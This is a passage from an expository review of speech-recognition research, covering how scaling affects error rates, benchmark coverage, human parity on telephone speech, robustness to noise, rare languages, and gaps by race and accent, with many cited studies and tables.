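| 100 times | 2.5% | 5.0% (2.0) | 8.0% (3.2) | 3.2% (1.3) |
| 1,000 times | 1.3% | 2.5% (2.0) | 5.0% (4.0) | 1.3% (1.0) |

With an exponent of 0.2, the absolute gap falls from 10 points to 3.8 while the ratio doubles. With an exponent of 0.1, even the absolute gap grows at first, reaching 10.9 points after the first tenfold increase. With an exponent of 0.4, the group that started with twice the error rate catches up.

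As speech recognizers grow, their error rate in other languages can rise or fall relative to their error rate in English. Chen and colleagues trained models of 0.25 to 18 billion parameters on the same data, which included about 12 hours each of Swahili and Somali. The smallest model's error rate was 3.0 times as high for Swahili as for English, and the largest model's was 2.3 times as high. For Somali, the ratio rose from 5.7 to 9.2. The amount of training data can't explain this difference, since it was almost the same for both languages.

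Held and colleagues looked for the same effect in 255 text-only language models by comparing how well they predicted written English from different countries. Predictions improved for every variety as training compute grew, but Canadian English gained on US English, Singaporean English kept pace, and Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind. These shifts were small, less than 1% per tenfold increase in compute. In these experiments, adding only more training data of the same mixture improved predictions for all varieties almost exactly in parallel, as in the equal-exponent case, and left the inequality as it was. Enlarging only the model narrowed some gaps and widened others.

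However, exponents for individual groups are hard to estimate. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports fits that changed substantially when the researchers added or dropped a few data points. In its medical data, performance on some groups did not improve at all when their share of the training examples increased, so a power law based on the amount of data from each group fit those results poorly.

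Supporters of scaling can answer that ratios matter less as errors become rare. A user whose error rate falls from 20% to 2.5% now has a usable product, even if another user's has fallen to 1.3%. The pure power law also leaves out the error floor. If 2% of words are unintelligible for both groups, the ratio in the equal-exponent case falls from 2 to about 1.4 after a thousandfold increase, because the shared errors make up more of each total. But if the groups have different floors, for example because the reference transcripts are less reliable for one accent than for another, a gap remains.

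### Developers protect what they test

New recognizers do not improve on their predecessors in every respect, and developers are unlikely to notice a decline that none of their tests cover. Metzger and colleagues therefore reviewed the tests described in ten technical reports, which cover 16 prominent recognizers from 2021 to 2025, from companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Google and NVIDIA. The reports contain 61 evaluations on speech datasets, only 12 of which used a dataset meant to represent a range of English accents. The reports for Whisper and NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen account for seven of the 12, and four reports had none. Developers tested every system on mainstream US English, often in several settings, such as audiobooks, telephone calls and lectures.

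The researchers compare benchmarks to the regression tests that programmers run to check that a change has not broken something that worked before. Many teams have goals other than record accuracy in English. Meta built its MMS system to cover more than a thousand languages, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University built OWSM to reproduce Whisper with public data. These teams still run the standard benchmarks to check that English has not suffered much, but the benchmarks cover mostly mainstream English, so a loss on Nigerian or Vietnamese accents can reach the released product unnoticed. The researchers' measurements fit this account. Average setbacks were larger for the minority accent than for the standard one in all eight datasets, though the difference was statistically significant in only six.

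Efforts to broaden testing can miss accents too. Native speakers were recruited for each of the 102 languages in the FLEURS benchmark, but Metzger and colleagues found that its English recordings represent a mainstream US variety. Coverage may be thinner still for speakers of other languages, since companies typically evaluate their recognizers on English, according to Zhang et al. Developers have known about the general problem since at least 2021, when Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google wrote in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that systems with impressive benchmark results struggled to generalize to other uses.

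The count is limited to published tests, but companies also test privately, and at least one has looked for neglected groups among its own users. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, worked with data from Amazon's voice assistant. They identified badly served groups from geographic and demographic information, and by clustering similar voices without human labels. They then trained the model more often on speech from underrepresented groups. This narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups without reducing overall accuracy.

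This is the best reply to the argument about testing, since it shows that neglect is a habit developers can change. Rolf and colleagues mention a similar case in face recognition. After a 2018 study called *Gender Shades* exposed high error rates for certain groups, companies collected more pictures of those groups, which often improved overall accuracy too. In both cases, though, somebody first measured the group's errors, and the improvement then came from changing the training data. The cases are evidence that the flaw was fixable, but only weak evidence that general growth would have fixed it.

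### Training rewards likely text

Another argument concerns what these systems learn to do. Training teaches the text-writing part of a recognizer or translator to give a high probability to the words that came next in the training examples, but the most likely words are sometimes wrong.

Suppose a system translates from a language whose pronouns do not indicate gender, and 80% of the doctors in its training text are "he" and 20% are "she". If a sentence contains no other clue, the model minimizes its expected penalty by giving "he" a probability of 80%. Ten times as much text from the same sources makes that estimate more precise, but it remains 80%. If the system always writes the most likely word, it will choose "he" every time, making its output more one-sided than its training text.

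More data would help if it were also more varied, but a larger dataset isn't necessarily more varied. Emily Bender and colleagues made this point about internet text in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), and Metzger and colleagues cite it in criticizing speech datasets that are promoted for their hours of audio but come with little information about the speakers. Chen and colleagues found some support for it in speech recognition. When they added more training data from the same sources, accuracy soon stopped improving for several languages. Accuracy for Korean, Polish and Dutch then improved considerably after the team added recordings from YouTube. These recordings also doubled the total hours of training data, but earlier doublings had improved accuracy for these languages only slightly.

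A strong model of likely text can also cause a recognizer to invent words. Older statistical recognizers multiplied the probability of the sound given the text by the probability of the text. If the recording is silent or unintelligible, the first factor is about the same for every sentence, so the second determines the output. Modern decoders do not calculate the two factors separately, but they have the same problem. Unless a model has learned to output nothing when there is no speech, getting better at predicting English text may only make its invented words more convincing.

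Chen and colleagues tested something close to this by giving their models recordings in Thai, Afrikaans and Vietnamese labeled as English. Thirteen volunteers rated the coherence of the resulting English from 1 to 5. The average was 1.9 for the smallest model, 4.8 for the one with 9 billion parameters and 4.4 for the largest. From an Afrikaans sentence about the citizens of Vatican City being Roman Catholic, the smallest model produced "Alabarkers fan diva", an obvious error, while the 9-billion-parameter model produced "All the birds catch the worm." The experiment does not measure how often this happens in normal use, because the wrong label forced the mistake and the researchers kept only recordings that produced fairly coherent text. But it suggests that mistakes become harder to spot as models grow.

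The reply is that training rewards text that is likely given the audio, so a better model should also be better at distinguishing words the audio supports from words it doesn't. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out parts of recordings, a recognizer built on the language model Qwen3 inserted far fewer words than any of the Whisper models, even though its training included much more text. Recognizers built on language models also did not have consistently larger racial gaps than Whisper. These systems differ in their training data and in how they process sound, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the language model, but it counts against the simple prediction that better modeling of likely text worsens both inserted words and racial gaps.

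Research on text-only models suggests that growth can make a model better at resisting misinformation but worse at ignoring noise. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how strongly earlier text sways a model's next prediction. In one family of models, all with the same training goal, the influence of false statements fell by about 45% with each tenfold increase in size, while the influence of random words rose by about 43%.

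### Learning more from few examples

Supporters of scaling have a more general answer to the arguments about groups. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, in which case the groups with the least data would gain the most. A formula from Rolf and colleagues helps to show what this requires:

error for a group = s × n^(−p) + t × N^(−q) + c

Here n is the number of training examples from the group, N is the number from everyone, and c is the group's floor. The first term falls as the group supplies more data. The second falls with data from anyone, because speakers with different accents share most of their words and grammar. The formula describes growth in data, but a larger model might also help a rare group, either by learning more from the group's own examples, which would lower the first term, or by transferring more from everyone else's, which would lower the second.

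If that happens, errors should fall by a larger share for rare kinds of speech than for common ones. Chen and colleagues found this when they enlarged their model from 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average error rate for the 50 languages with the least data fell from 59% to 45%, a drop of about 24%, while the rate for English fell by 12%. Held and colleagues found a similar convergence between academic subjects. With one collection of training text, their smallest training runs did 29% worse on humanities questions than on science and engineering questions. With a hundred times the compute, the difference was within 5%.

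In their results for regional English, however, the varieties with the fewest speakers online when the test texts were collected tended to improve the slowest, with a correlation of more than 0.8 for each of the three training collections. Transfer from other speakers evidently did not make up for scarce data there. Such transfer also needs some minimum amount of data to work. Chen and colleagues had only one hour of Japanese speech with English translations, and translation from Japanese barely improved even in models many times larger, while translation from four other languages clearly improved.

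## Noise, new settings and rare languages

The evidence that growth reduces errors looks strongest for background noise, unfamiliar recordings and languages with little training data, because error rates on all three have fallen a long way. It is harder to say how much further they could fall, but the error rates of good human listeners on the same recordings provide a comparison.

### Ten times as many errors as people

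In the 1990s, people recognized speech far more accurately than machines did. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) collected the lowest published error rates for both on six sets of recordings. Some of his figures are below, with the ratio between the two rates.

| Task | People | Best recognizer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.009% | 0.72% | 80 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% | 3 |
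| Newspaper sentences with car noise | 1% | 12.8% | 13 |
| Business news, close microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% | 17 |
| Business news, cheap microphone | 0.8% | 24% | 30 |
| Telephone conversations | 4% | 43% | 11 |

The comparison made both listeners and recognizers look better than they were. Listeners could often replay a recording, and the human error rates on the business-news test come from majority votes among three listeners. Individual listeners had an error rate of 1.9% on that test, averaged over all microphones, compared with 0.5% for the majority votes. Engineers had tuned each recognizer to its own test, and no single system could have achieved all the scores in the table.

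The car noise was at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, so the speech had ten times the power of the noise. At 0 decibels the two are equally powerful, and at −10 the noise has ten times the power of the speech. The recognizer's error rate was 12.8% with a procedure that measured a few seconds of noise alone and adjusted the stored sound patterns to match, and over 40% without it. Engineers at the time treated noise as a separate problem and wrote special methods for it.

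Lippmann thought that recognizers were bad at identifying speech sounds and compensated by relying on predictable wording. Listeners got 2% of words wrong in nonsense sentences built from a thousand-word vocabulary. A recognizer with a vocabulary of the same size got 17% wrong when it could not use word order as a clue, and 3.6% when it could. Lippmann recommended basic research on speech sounds, noise and casual conversation.

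### Parity on the telephone

Telephone conversation became the field's main measure of progress. The standard test uses Switchboard, a collection of calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. According to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), the error rate on Switchboard fell from 43% in 1995 to 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015. In October 2016, Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity.

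The claim of human parity depended on a new measurement of human performance. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, distrusted the familiar 4% figure for human error, which they traced to a "personal communication". They added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm without telling anyone there. One transcriber typed each piece and a second corrected it. The error rate was 5.9% for the transcribers and 5.8% for Microsoft's recognizer. On CallHome, a collection of more casual calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3% and 11.0%.

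IBM repeated the measurement with more careful transcribers. They replayed each recording three or four times, and a fourth person checked the work of the other three. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, reported these results alongside Microsoft's:

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
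| Microsoft's recognizer, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's recognizer, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft reached a 5.1% word error rate on Switchboard a few months later. By then, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) had accepted in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* that human performance varies with how much effort the transcribers make.

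The disagreement about CallHome was more serious. Even the least accurate of IBM's three transcribers had an error rate of only 8.7% before any checking. Saon and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to Microsoft's transcribers leaving out many more words. They called parity on CallHome "a distant dream" and said Switchboard was easier for machines because 36 of its 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, and because nearly all the available training calls were, like Switchboard's, between strangers. IBM's recognizer came close to the best transcriber on Switchboard, but it made about 50% more errors than the best transcriber on CallHome, where the speakers knew each other.

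People and machines can also make different kinds of errors at the same overall rate. *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) rescored Microsoft's transcripts and again found no significant overall difference between the two. But people mostly omitted words, many of them fillers and acknowledgments such as "uh-huh", while the recognizer more often wrote a wrong word. On CallHome, it was 80% more likely than the transcribers to misrecognize a content word, such as a noun or verb, and about three times as likely to insert one. These mistakes are usually worse than omitting an "uh-huh" for someone who needs to know what a caller said.

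Machines eventually pulled ahead of people on Switchboard. In 2022 the company Mod9 had a linguist correct the reference transcripts, which contained many errors and awkward conventions. The linguist could consult transcripts by people but none by recognizers. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the corrections and fairer scoring rules halved the measured error rate of IBM's newest research system, from 4.6% to 2.3%. The best human transcription service scored 4.3%. Much of the apparent floor on error rates came from the reference transcripts, as Hestness and colleagues had expected of such floors. IBM's system still had advantages over the human service. Its developers had tuned its settings on the test itself, most of the speakers were in its training data, and it received recordings already cut into utterances.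 Commercial recognizers that had to process whole calls had error rates between 4.5% and 9.7%.

The last stretch of this progress came without larger training sets. Between 2016 and 2017 Microsoft kept the same training data, about 2,000 hours of calls plus written text, but added another type of network, let the language model use the whole preceding conversation, and improved how it combined the outputs of several models. More computation helped, since each combined system contains many networks, but the engineers also had to decide what to combine. *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, the journal version of Microsoft's claim, is more cautious than the first version, stating that recognizers approximate human performance "given sufficient matched training data".

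### Recordings unlike the training data

Most recordings that people want transcribed do not closely match the training data. Radford and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains how recognizers could beat people on a benchmark and do much worse elsewhere. The benchmark scores of recognizers and people measure different abilities, because developers usually train a recognizer on recordings from the same collection as the test, while a person takes the test without such preparation.

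To measure the same ability in both, the Whisper team tested their models only on collections that they had not deliberately used for training. They compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, Meta's encoder-only recognizer, that had learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. The two models had the same error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings:

| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper Large V2 | Errors removed |
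|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, clean) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Newspaper sentences read aloud | 7.7% | 3.9% | 49% |
| Volunteers' recordings (Common Voice) | 29.9% | 9.0% | 70% |
| Telephone calls (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% | 51% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% | 54% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% | 46% |

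On the 13 test sets other than clean LibriSpeech, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average, a difference that did not show up in the audiobook scores. Radford and colleagues also found that on other recordings, models trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as the one person they tested, while the best Whisper models roughly matched that person. In a separate test on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, four human transcription services beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and a service that combined people with software beat it by 1.15 points.

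Size cannot be the main reason for Whisper's lead, because the smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters, did about as well on the unfamiliar tests as the best model trained on LibriSpeech. On LibriSpeech itself, the small Whisper model did much worse, with an error rate of 6.7%. Varied training data is a better explanation, but there also had to be enough of it. The medium-sized Whisper model trained on only 3,405 hours had an error rate of 30.5% on a similar group of English tests, no better than wav2vec 2.0's average of 29.3%.

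Specialized recognizers still did better on the kind of speech they were built for. Whisper's word error rate on Switchboard phone calls was 13.8%, more than twice what Microsoft and IBM had reported five years earlier with recognizers built for such calls, though differences in scoring may account for part of the gap.

### Listening in noise

Whisper's advantage grew as recordings got noisier. Radford and colleagues added white noise or crowded-pub noise to audiobook recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other models, all of which had LibriSpeech in their training data. When the speech was 40 decibels louder than the noise, which made the noise barely noticeable, many of the other models were more accurate. Once the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the pub noise, Whisper beat them all. *Novel Speech Recognition Systems Applied to Forensics within Child Exploitation*, an independent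 comparison of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 in seven languages, also reports the clearest advantage for Whisper on the worst recordings. wav2vec 2.0 did better in some cases, including on a collection of Spanish volunteers' recordings.

*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native listeners of British English with small and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper on the same recorded sentences. Speakers recorded the sentences with and without face masks, and the researchers added either pub noise or a steady hiss with the same mix of frequencies as speech. People did better than both versions of wav2vec 2.0 and the small Whisper. The large Whisper did better than people in every condition except pub noise, where the two were level. In 1997, the best recognizer made over ten times as many errors as people in car noise, so the gap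 between recognizers and people in noise has largely closed for isolated English sentences.

Growth explains much of the improvement here, since no one gave Whisper a noise-measuring procedure like the one in Lippmann's comparison. But the large model differed from the small one in both parameters and training data, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* puts the training data at more than 500 years of continuous speech for the large model and over 75 years for the default one. Such recognizers did reach human accuracy, but as Moore predicted, they needed many human lifetimes of speech to do so.

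Outside English the result is less favorable. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, mixed 40 Arabic sentences with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. The study measured the percentage of words that listeners and recognizers got right:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Whisper | Sighted listeners, normal hearing | Blind listeners | Hearing-impaired listeners |
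|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 decibels | 94% | 95% | 98% | 80% |
| +5 decibels | 85% | 88% | 95% | 65% |
| −5 decibels | 70% | 75% | 90% | 45% |
| −10 decibels | 55% | 60% | 85% | 25% |

Whisper stayed within five points of the sighted listeners at every noise level, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. The blind listeners, most of them blind from birth, did far better than both. They understood much of the speech even in the loudest noise, so a recognizer could do better than the average person. The study tested only 10 blind listeners, 10 with hearing loss and 20 others, and all of them could replay each sentence as often as they liked. Its results by type of sentence are inconsistent with these averages, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

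Aldholmi also describes an earlier experiment on English spoken by second-language speakers. Of four recognizers, only the large Whisper model matched or beat people, and only when the noise was fairly weak. Across these studies, the best recognizers performed about as well as ordinary listeners in steady noise, and any advantage they had shrank or disappeared when the noise was loud or contained other voices.

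### Distant microphones, overlapping voices and crafted noise

When Microsoft claimed human parity in 2016, it listed recognizing speech at parties, on highways and when several people talk at once as remaining work. A year later, it added noisy rooms with distant microphones. A microphone across the room picks up echoes from the walls as well as the voice, and people in meetings interrupt each other. A recognizer that writes a single stream of text has no natural way to record two sentences spoken at the same time.

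The meeting recordings in the Whisper comparison separate some of these difficulties, because headsets and a distant microphone captured the same kind of conversation. Moving from the headsets to the distant microphone raised the error rate from 37.0% to 67.6% with wav2vec 2.0, and from 16.9% to 36.4% with Whisper. The gap shrank from 31 points to 20, but the ratio grew from 1.8 to 2.2. Whisper's much larger training set therefore reduced errors on distant speech considerably, but by a smaller proportion than on close speech. The distant recordings had the smallest relative improvement of the 12 unfamiliar collections.

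An error rate of 36% makes a meeting transcript hard to use. Echo alone causes part of the remaining problem. Aldholmi cites a study in which reverberation without any other noise added 2 to 16 percentage points to Whisper's error rate, depending on model size.

A recognizer that copes well with ordinary noise, such as that of a pub, is still poorly protected against noise designed to mislead it. An attacker with access to a model can calculate a disturbance that listeners hardly notice but that ruins the transcript or replaces it with words the attacker chose. Researchers have fooled Whisper this way, as they had fooled earlier recognizers. Training on varied recordings prepares a model for the sounds in those recordings, but an attacker searches for whatever sound the model handles worst.

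### What size does for rare languages

Whisper's largest model has 1.55 billion parameters, and its training data is private. The OWLS project, by Chen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, used public data to train 13 encoder-decoder speech recognizers for up to 150 languages. Seven of them, from 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, learned from the same 180,000 hours of speech with the same training settings. Others, each with 1 billion parameters, learned from 11,000 to 360,000 hours. This let the researchers vary model size and data separately.

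On six English benchmarks, the average error rate fell from 12.1% with the smallest model to 6.3% with the 9-billion-parameter one. Chen and colleagues report an 11.3% reduction between 2 and 9 billion parameters, which implies a rate of about 7.1% at 2 billion. The first eightfold increase in size therefore cut the error rate by about five percentage points, and the next 4.5-fold increase cut it by less than one. The researchers present this as a test of robustness across different kinds of recording, but all six collections also supplied training data, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar settings than the Whisper comparison.

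Increasing model size from 1 to 9 billion parameters helped rare languages more than English. The average error rate for the 50 languages with the least training data, all under 35 hours, fell by twice the percentage that the English rate did, but was still 45%. Within a single language, model size predicted the error rate very well. The amount of training data explained only about half the variation between languages, partly because some spelling systems are easier to learn than others.

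A recognizer that gets 45% of words wrong is still of little practical use, and it would probably make more errors on recordings of a different kind from those in the test. The test recordings came from FLEURS, a collection that also provided about 10 hours of training speech per language, and for many of the rarest languages that must have been most of the training speech the models had. More data in these languages might reduce errors more than a larger model would. If Whisper's trend across languages applied here, nine times the data would remove about 42% of the errors, compared with the 24% that a ninefold increase in parameters removed.

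Datasets often grow without adding any data in these languages. When Chen and colleagues doubled their collection with speech from YouTube, English gained 75,000 hours, but Hausa and Zulu gained none. The hours for each language also help show whether the new recordings improved results through their variety or their quantity. Korean gained nearly 11,000 hours on top of 1,000, so quantity could explain its improvement. Dutch gained only 1,200 on top of 1,700, which is less than a doubling, and earlier doublings had barely helped it, so variety is the more likely cause of its improvement.

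Some abilities appeared only in larger models. The smallest OWLS model produced unintelligible translations from English into 9 of 15 languages, while the 9-billion-parameter model did reasonably well in 12. The 9-billion model's BLEU score for English to German was 28.9, against 16.6 for the 1-billion model. Larger models were also much better at writing Taiwanese Mandarin, which uses traditional Chinese characters and was rarer in the training data than the mainland variety. The share of wrong characters fell from 50.2% in the smallest model to 18.7% in the largest. Even small models identified the sounds well, but the larger ones were better at choosing between characters that sound the same.

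Translation from Japanese did not improve because the models had only one hour of translation examples. They had learned from 18,900 hours of Japanese speech with Japanese transcripts and recognized the language well, but this did not make up for the lack of translations.

To test speech that mixes languages, researchers replaced some words in sentences from 12 languages with English ones and had bilingual volunteers read them aloud. Larger models made considerably fewer errors when the other language also used the Latin alphabet, as Portuguese does. They did no better on mixed Chinese and English, even though the training data included 16,000 hours of Chinese and 73,000 of English. The data probably included few recordings in which speakers switched between the two.

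For a language absent from the training data, a larger model did not help by itself. On Quechua, an indigenous language of Peru, the smallest model got 36.9% of characters wrong and the largest got 41.3% wrong. The researchers then gave the models three similar recordings with transcripts alongside each test recording, as examples to use without further training. The smallest model's error rate fell only to 34.5%, while the largest model's fell to 28.1% and the 9-billion-parameter model's to 27.4%. The larger models made better use of the examples, but this method still requires people to record and transcribe speech in the language.

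## Error gaps by race and accent

English has more transcribed speech than any other language, yet recognizers make far more errors on some English speakers than on others. As systems have grown, error rates have fallen for most groups that researchers have measured. It is harder to tell whether the gaps between groups have narrowed, because the answer depends on which groups and models researchers compare and how they measure the gap.

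### Five commercial recognizers in 2020

The usual reference is a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University. They tested recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five US cities, matching the recordings by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap of 16 percentage points and a ratio of about 1.8. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports a ratio of about 1.6 for Google.

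A recognizer of that period could make errors because its acoustic model misidentified a speaker's sounds or because its language model treated the speaker's words and grammar as unlikely. To separate these causes, Koenecke and colleagues compared error rates on short phrases that both Black and white speakers had said. The gap was just as large, so differences in wording could not explain it. They had no access to the companies' language models, so they ran the transcripts through three public ones, Transformer-XL, GPT and GPT-2. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022) recounts that these models gave higher probability to standard English grammar but still predicted the Black speakers' words better on average.

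Koenecke told Communications of the ACM that the disparity arose in the acoustic model, and that much of it probably came from a lack of training data from African Americans. Larger training collections might remove this cause if they contain more speech from African Americans. But the test on identical phrases did not rule out recording quality as another explanation, because one recording of a phrase may come from a much worse microphone than the other.

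### Recording quality and dialect

The Black speakers' interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which different teams recorded over several decades with different equipment. The white speakers were Californians whose interviews came from a separate collection. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov noted in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024) that the commercial systems had done worst on speakers from Princeville, North Carolina, whose interviews are on tape. The systems had done about as well on speakers from Rochester, New York, whose interviews are digital, as on the white Californians.

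Li and colleagues tested how recording quality affects Whisper Large V2. Its error rate was 56% on the Princeville interviews, but between 25% and 27% on digital recordings from two places in Georgia. On 316 utterances from similar interviews with Princeville residents in a professionally recorded documentary, the error rate was 29%. Poor recording could therefore account for up to half of the errors on the Princeville tapes. However, the film's editors may have chosen clear speakers and passages, which would make the effect of recording quality look larger than it is.

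Princeville's speech is unusual in its wording too. Li and colleagues trained small language models on the transcripts from each location, and all six models from elsewhere predicted Princeville's text worst. The most distinctive dialect in CORAAL is therefore also on some of the worst recordings, and we can't tell from the 2020 figures how much of the error is due to dialect and how much to recording quality.

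Collections with more uniform recordings still show a gap. Meta built Fair-Speech by having Americans read the same prompted sentences. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognizers on it, and all nine made the most errors on Black speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of consistently high quality from Washington State. The speakers read listed words in the frame "write ___ today", so neither wording nor region differed between groups. The table gives the word error rates, with the Yakama, an Indigenous people of the region, in the last row.

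| Speakers | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| Chicano | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

IBM's system made no more errors on African American speakers than on white ones, and Amazon's gap was only two points, although Scott and colleagues described the gaps as consistent across systems. Each group had four speakers, so one unusual voice could shift its error rate considerably. The researchers tested the systems in 2022, though the audit appeared in October 2025 and in conference proceedings in May 2026. The gap was smaller than in 2020, but this is not evidence of progress, because a word list read aloud is much easier to transcribe than an interview.

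The audit is more informative about causes. Errors in transcribing African American speakers often occurred on particular vowels. Many people in the Pacific Northwest pronounce "cot" and "caught" the same way. Many African American speakers pronounce them differently, and some pronounce "pen" like "pin". A recognizer that has learned the majority's vowels can easily choose the wrong word for these speakers.

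Grammar also contributes to the gap. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured the effect of two dialect features in 10,036 utterances by 223 CORAAL speakers. Speakers may simplify the consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes", and they may leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Simplified consonants mainly affected the transcription of the word itself, while a missing verb had a larger effect on the error rate of the whole utterance. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, but neither clearly made the other worse. These results complicate the conclusion that the acoustic model was the main cause, since a recognizer can identify every sound in "she happy" correctly and still make an error because it predicts another word.

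Mojarad and Tang tested five speech recognizers of three designs, and for some of these they could compare larger or better-trained versions with weaker ones. The stronger versions made fewer errors overall, but the additional errors associated with each feature of African American English did not consistently shrink. This is what one would expect if growth improved recognition for everyone without teaching the models much about the dialect. African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open collections of text for training language models, according to research Mojarad and Tang cite, and common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English. Its share would stay just as small in a larger collection built with the same filters.

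### Sixteen recognizers from 2021 to 2025

Gaps by accent extend beyond the United States. In a 2023 audit of popular commercial services, cited by Mojarad and Tang, DiChristofano and colleagues found that accuracy was related to the geopolitical standing of a speaker's country of birth, even after they controlled for linguistic differences.

Metzger and colleagues tested whether such gaps shrink as new systems appear by running 16 recognizers on eight datasets that none of the developers had used in their own tests. The oldest recognizer was Mozilla's DeepSpeech, from October 2021, and the newest was Meta's Omnilingual ASR, from November 2025. In each dataset, the researchers found the accent with the highest average error rate and subtracted a standard accent's error rate from that accent's error rate. The standard accent was mainstream US English in seven datasets and southern British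 English in the other.

The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish compared with southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented compared with US English. It narrowed significantly over time in only two datasets. In one, made up of sentences read by second-language speakers, even the system that did best on the Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers British and Irish accents, the gap shrank for most of the period but widened with each of the last three releases, including Google's commercial Chirp 3, returning to its average of about 9 points.

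Metzger and colleagues found no significant decline in the other six datasets, but their method could easily miss a slow or uneven one. They correlated the order of release with the size of the gap, and with only 16 systems, such a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant. One dataset also has just 22 second-language speakers, who describe a series of pictures, and a single US speaker, who is a member of the research team.

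The researchers also looked at every case in which a later system did worse than an earlier one. The table gives the average size of these setbacks in percentage points.

| Recordings | Worst-served accent | Its average setback | Standard accent's average setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sentences (L2-Arctic) | Vietnamese | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| Picture story (L2-Arctic) | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| One short passage (Speech Accent Archive) | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
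| British and Irish accents (OpenSLR83) | Irish | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| *The Little Prince* (ALLSSTAR) | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Declaration of Human Rights (ALLSSTAR) | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Short sentences, first list (ALLSSTAR) | Nkore | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Short sentences, second list (ALLSSTAR) | Nkore | 14.4 | 2.6 |

Part of this pattern follows from these speakers' higher initial error rates. If a new system makes 50% more errors for every group, an error rate of 20% rises by 10 percentage points and a rate of 4% rises by 2. The larger increases are real setbacks for the people affected, but they do not by themselves show that errors increased proportionally more for speakers with minority accents.

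The largest drop in accuracy from one release to the next was 65 points, between Whisper Large V2 and Meta's MMS, on short English sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Meta built MMS to transcribe more than a thousand languages. The tested version has 1 billion parameters, fewer than Whisper's 1.55 billion, so growth in parameters cannot have caused the drop. For one Vietnamese speaker, Whisper correctly wrote "Without a doubt, some of them have dinner engagements", while MMS wrote "wit dou a doubt some of them hapdiner engagements". MMS did not replace Whisper, so Nkore speakers who used Whisper saw no such drop.

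Omnilingual ASR shows that a larger, newer system can make more errors on accented speech. The tested version has 7 billion parameters, but its error rate on the Korean speakers' picture stories was 15.4 points higher than that of NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, which has 2.5 billion and came out four months earlier. However, Omnilingual covers more than 1,600 languages, and its developers may have accepted some loss in English to achieve that. Metzger and colleagues compared systems from different teams because they wanted to describe how the field represents minority accents, not to judge particular training methods. Their results are good evidence that newer systems do not automatically handle minority accents better, but measuring the effect of size or data would require more closely matched models.

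### Larger models in the same family

The April 2026 tests by Ginjala and colleagues included larger and smaller versions of Whisper and of two families built on language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR and IBM's Granite-Speech. The table below shows their error rates on Fair-Speech, with about 26,000 recordings from seven ethnic groups. The last column is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest.

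| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Black–white gap (points) | Black–white ratio | Ratio across seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 | 1.77 | 4.04 |
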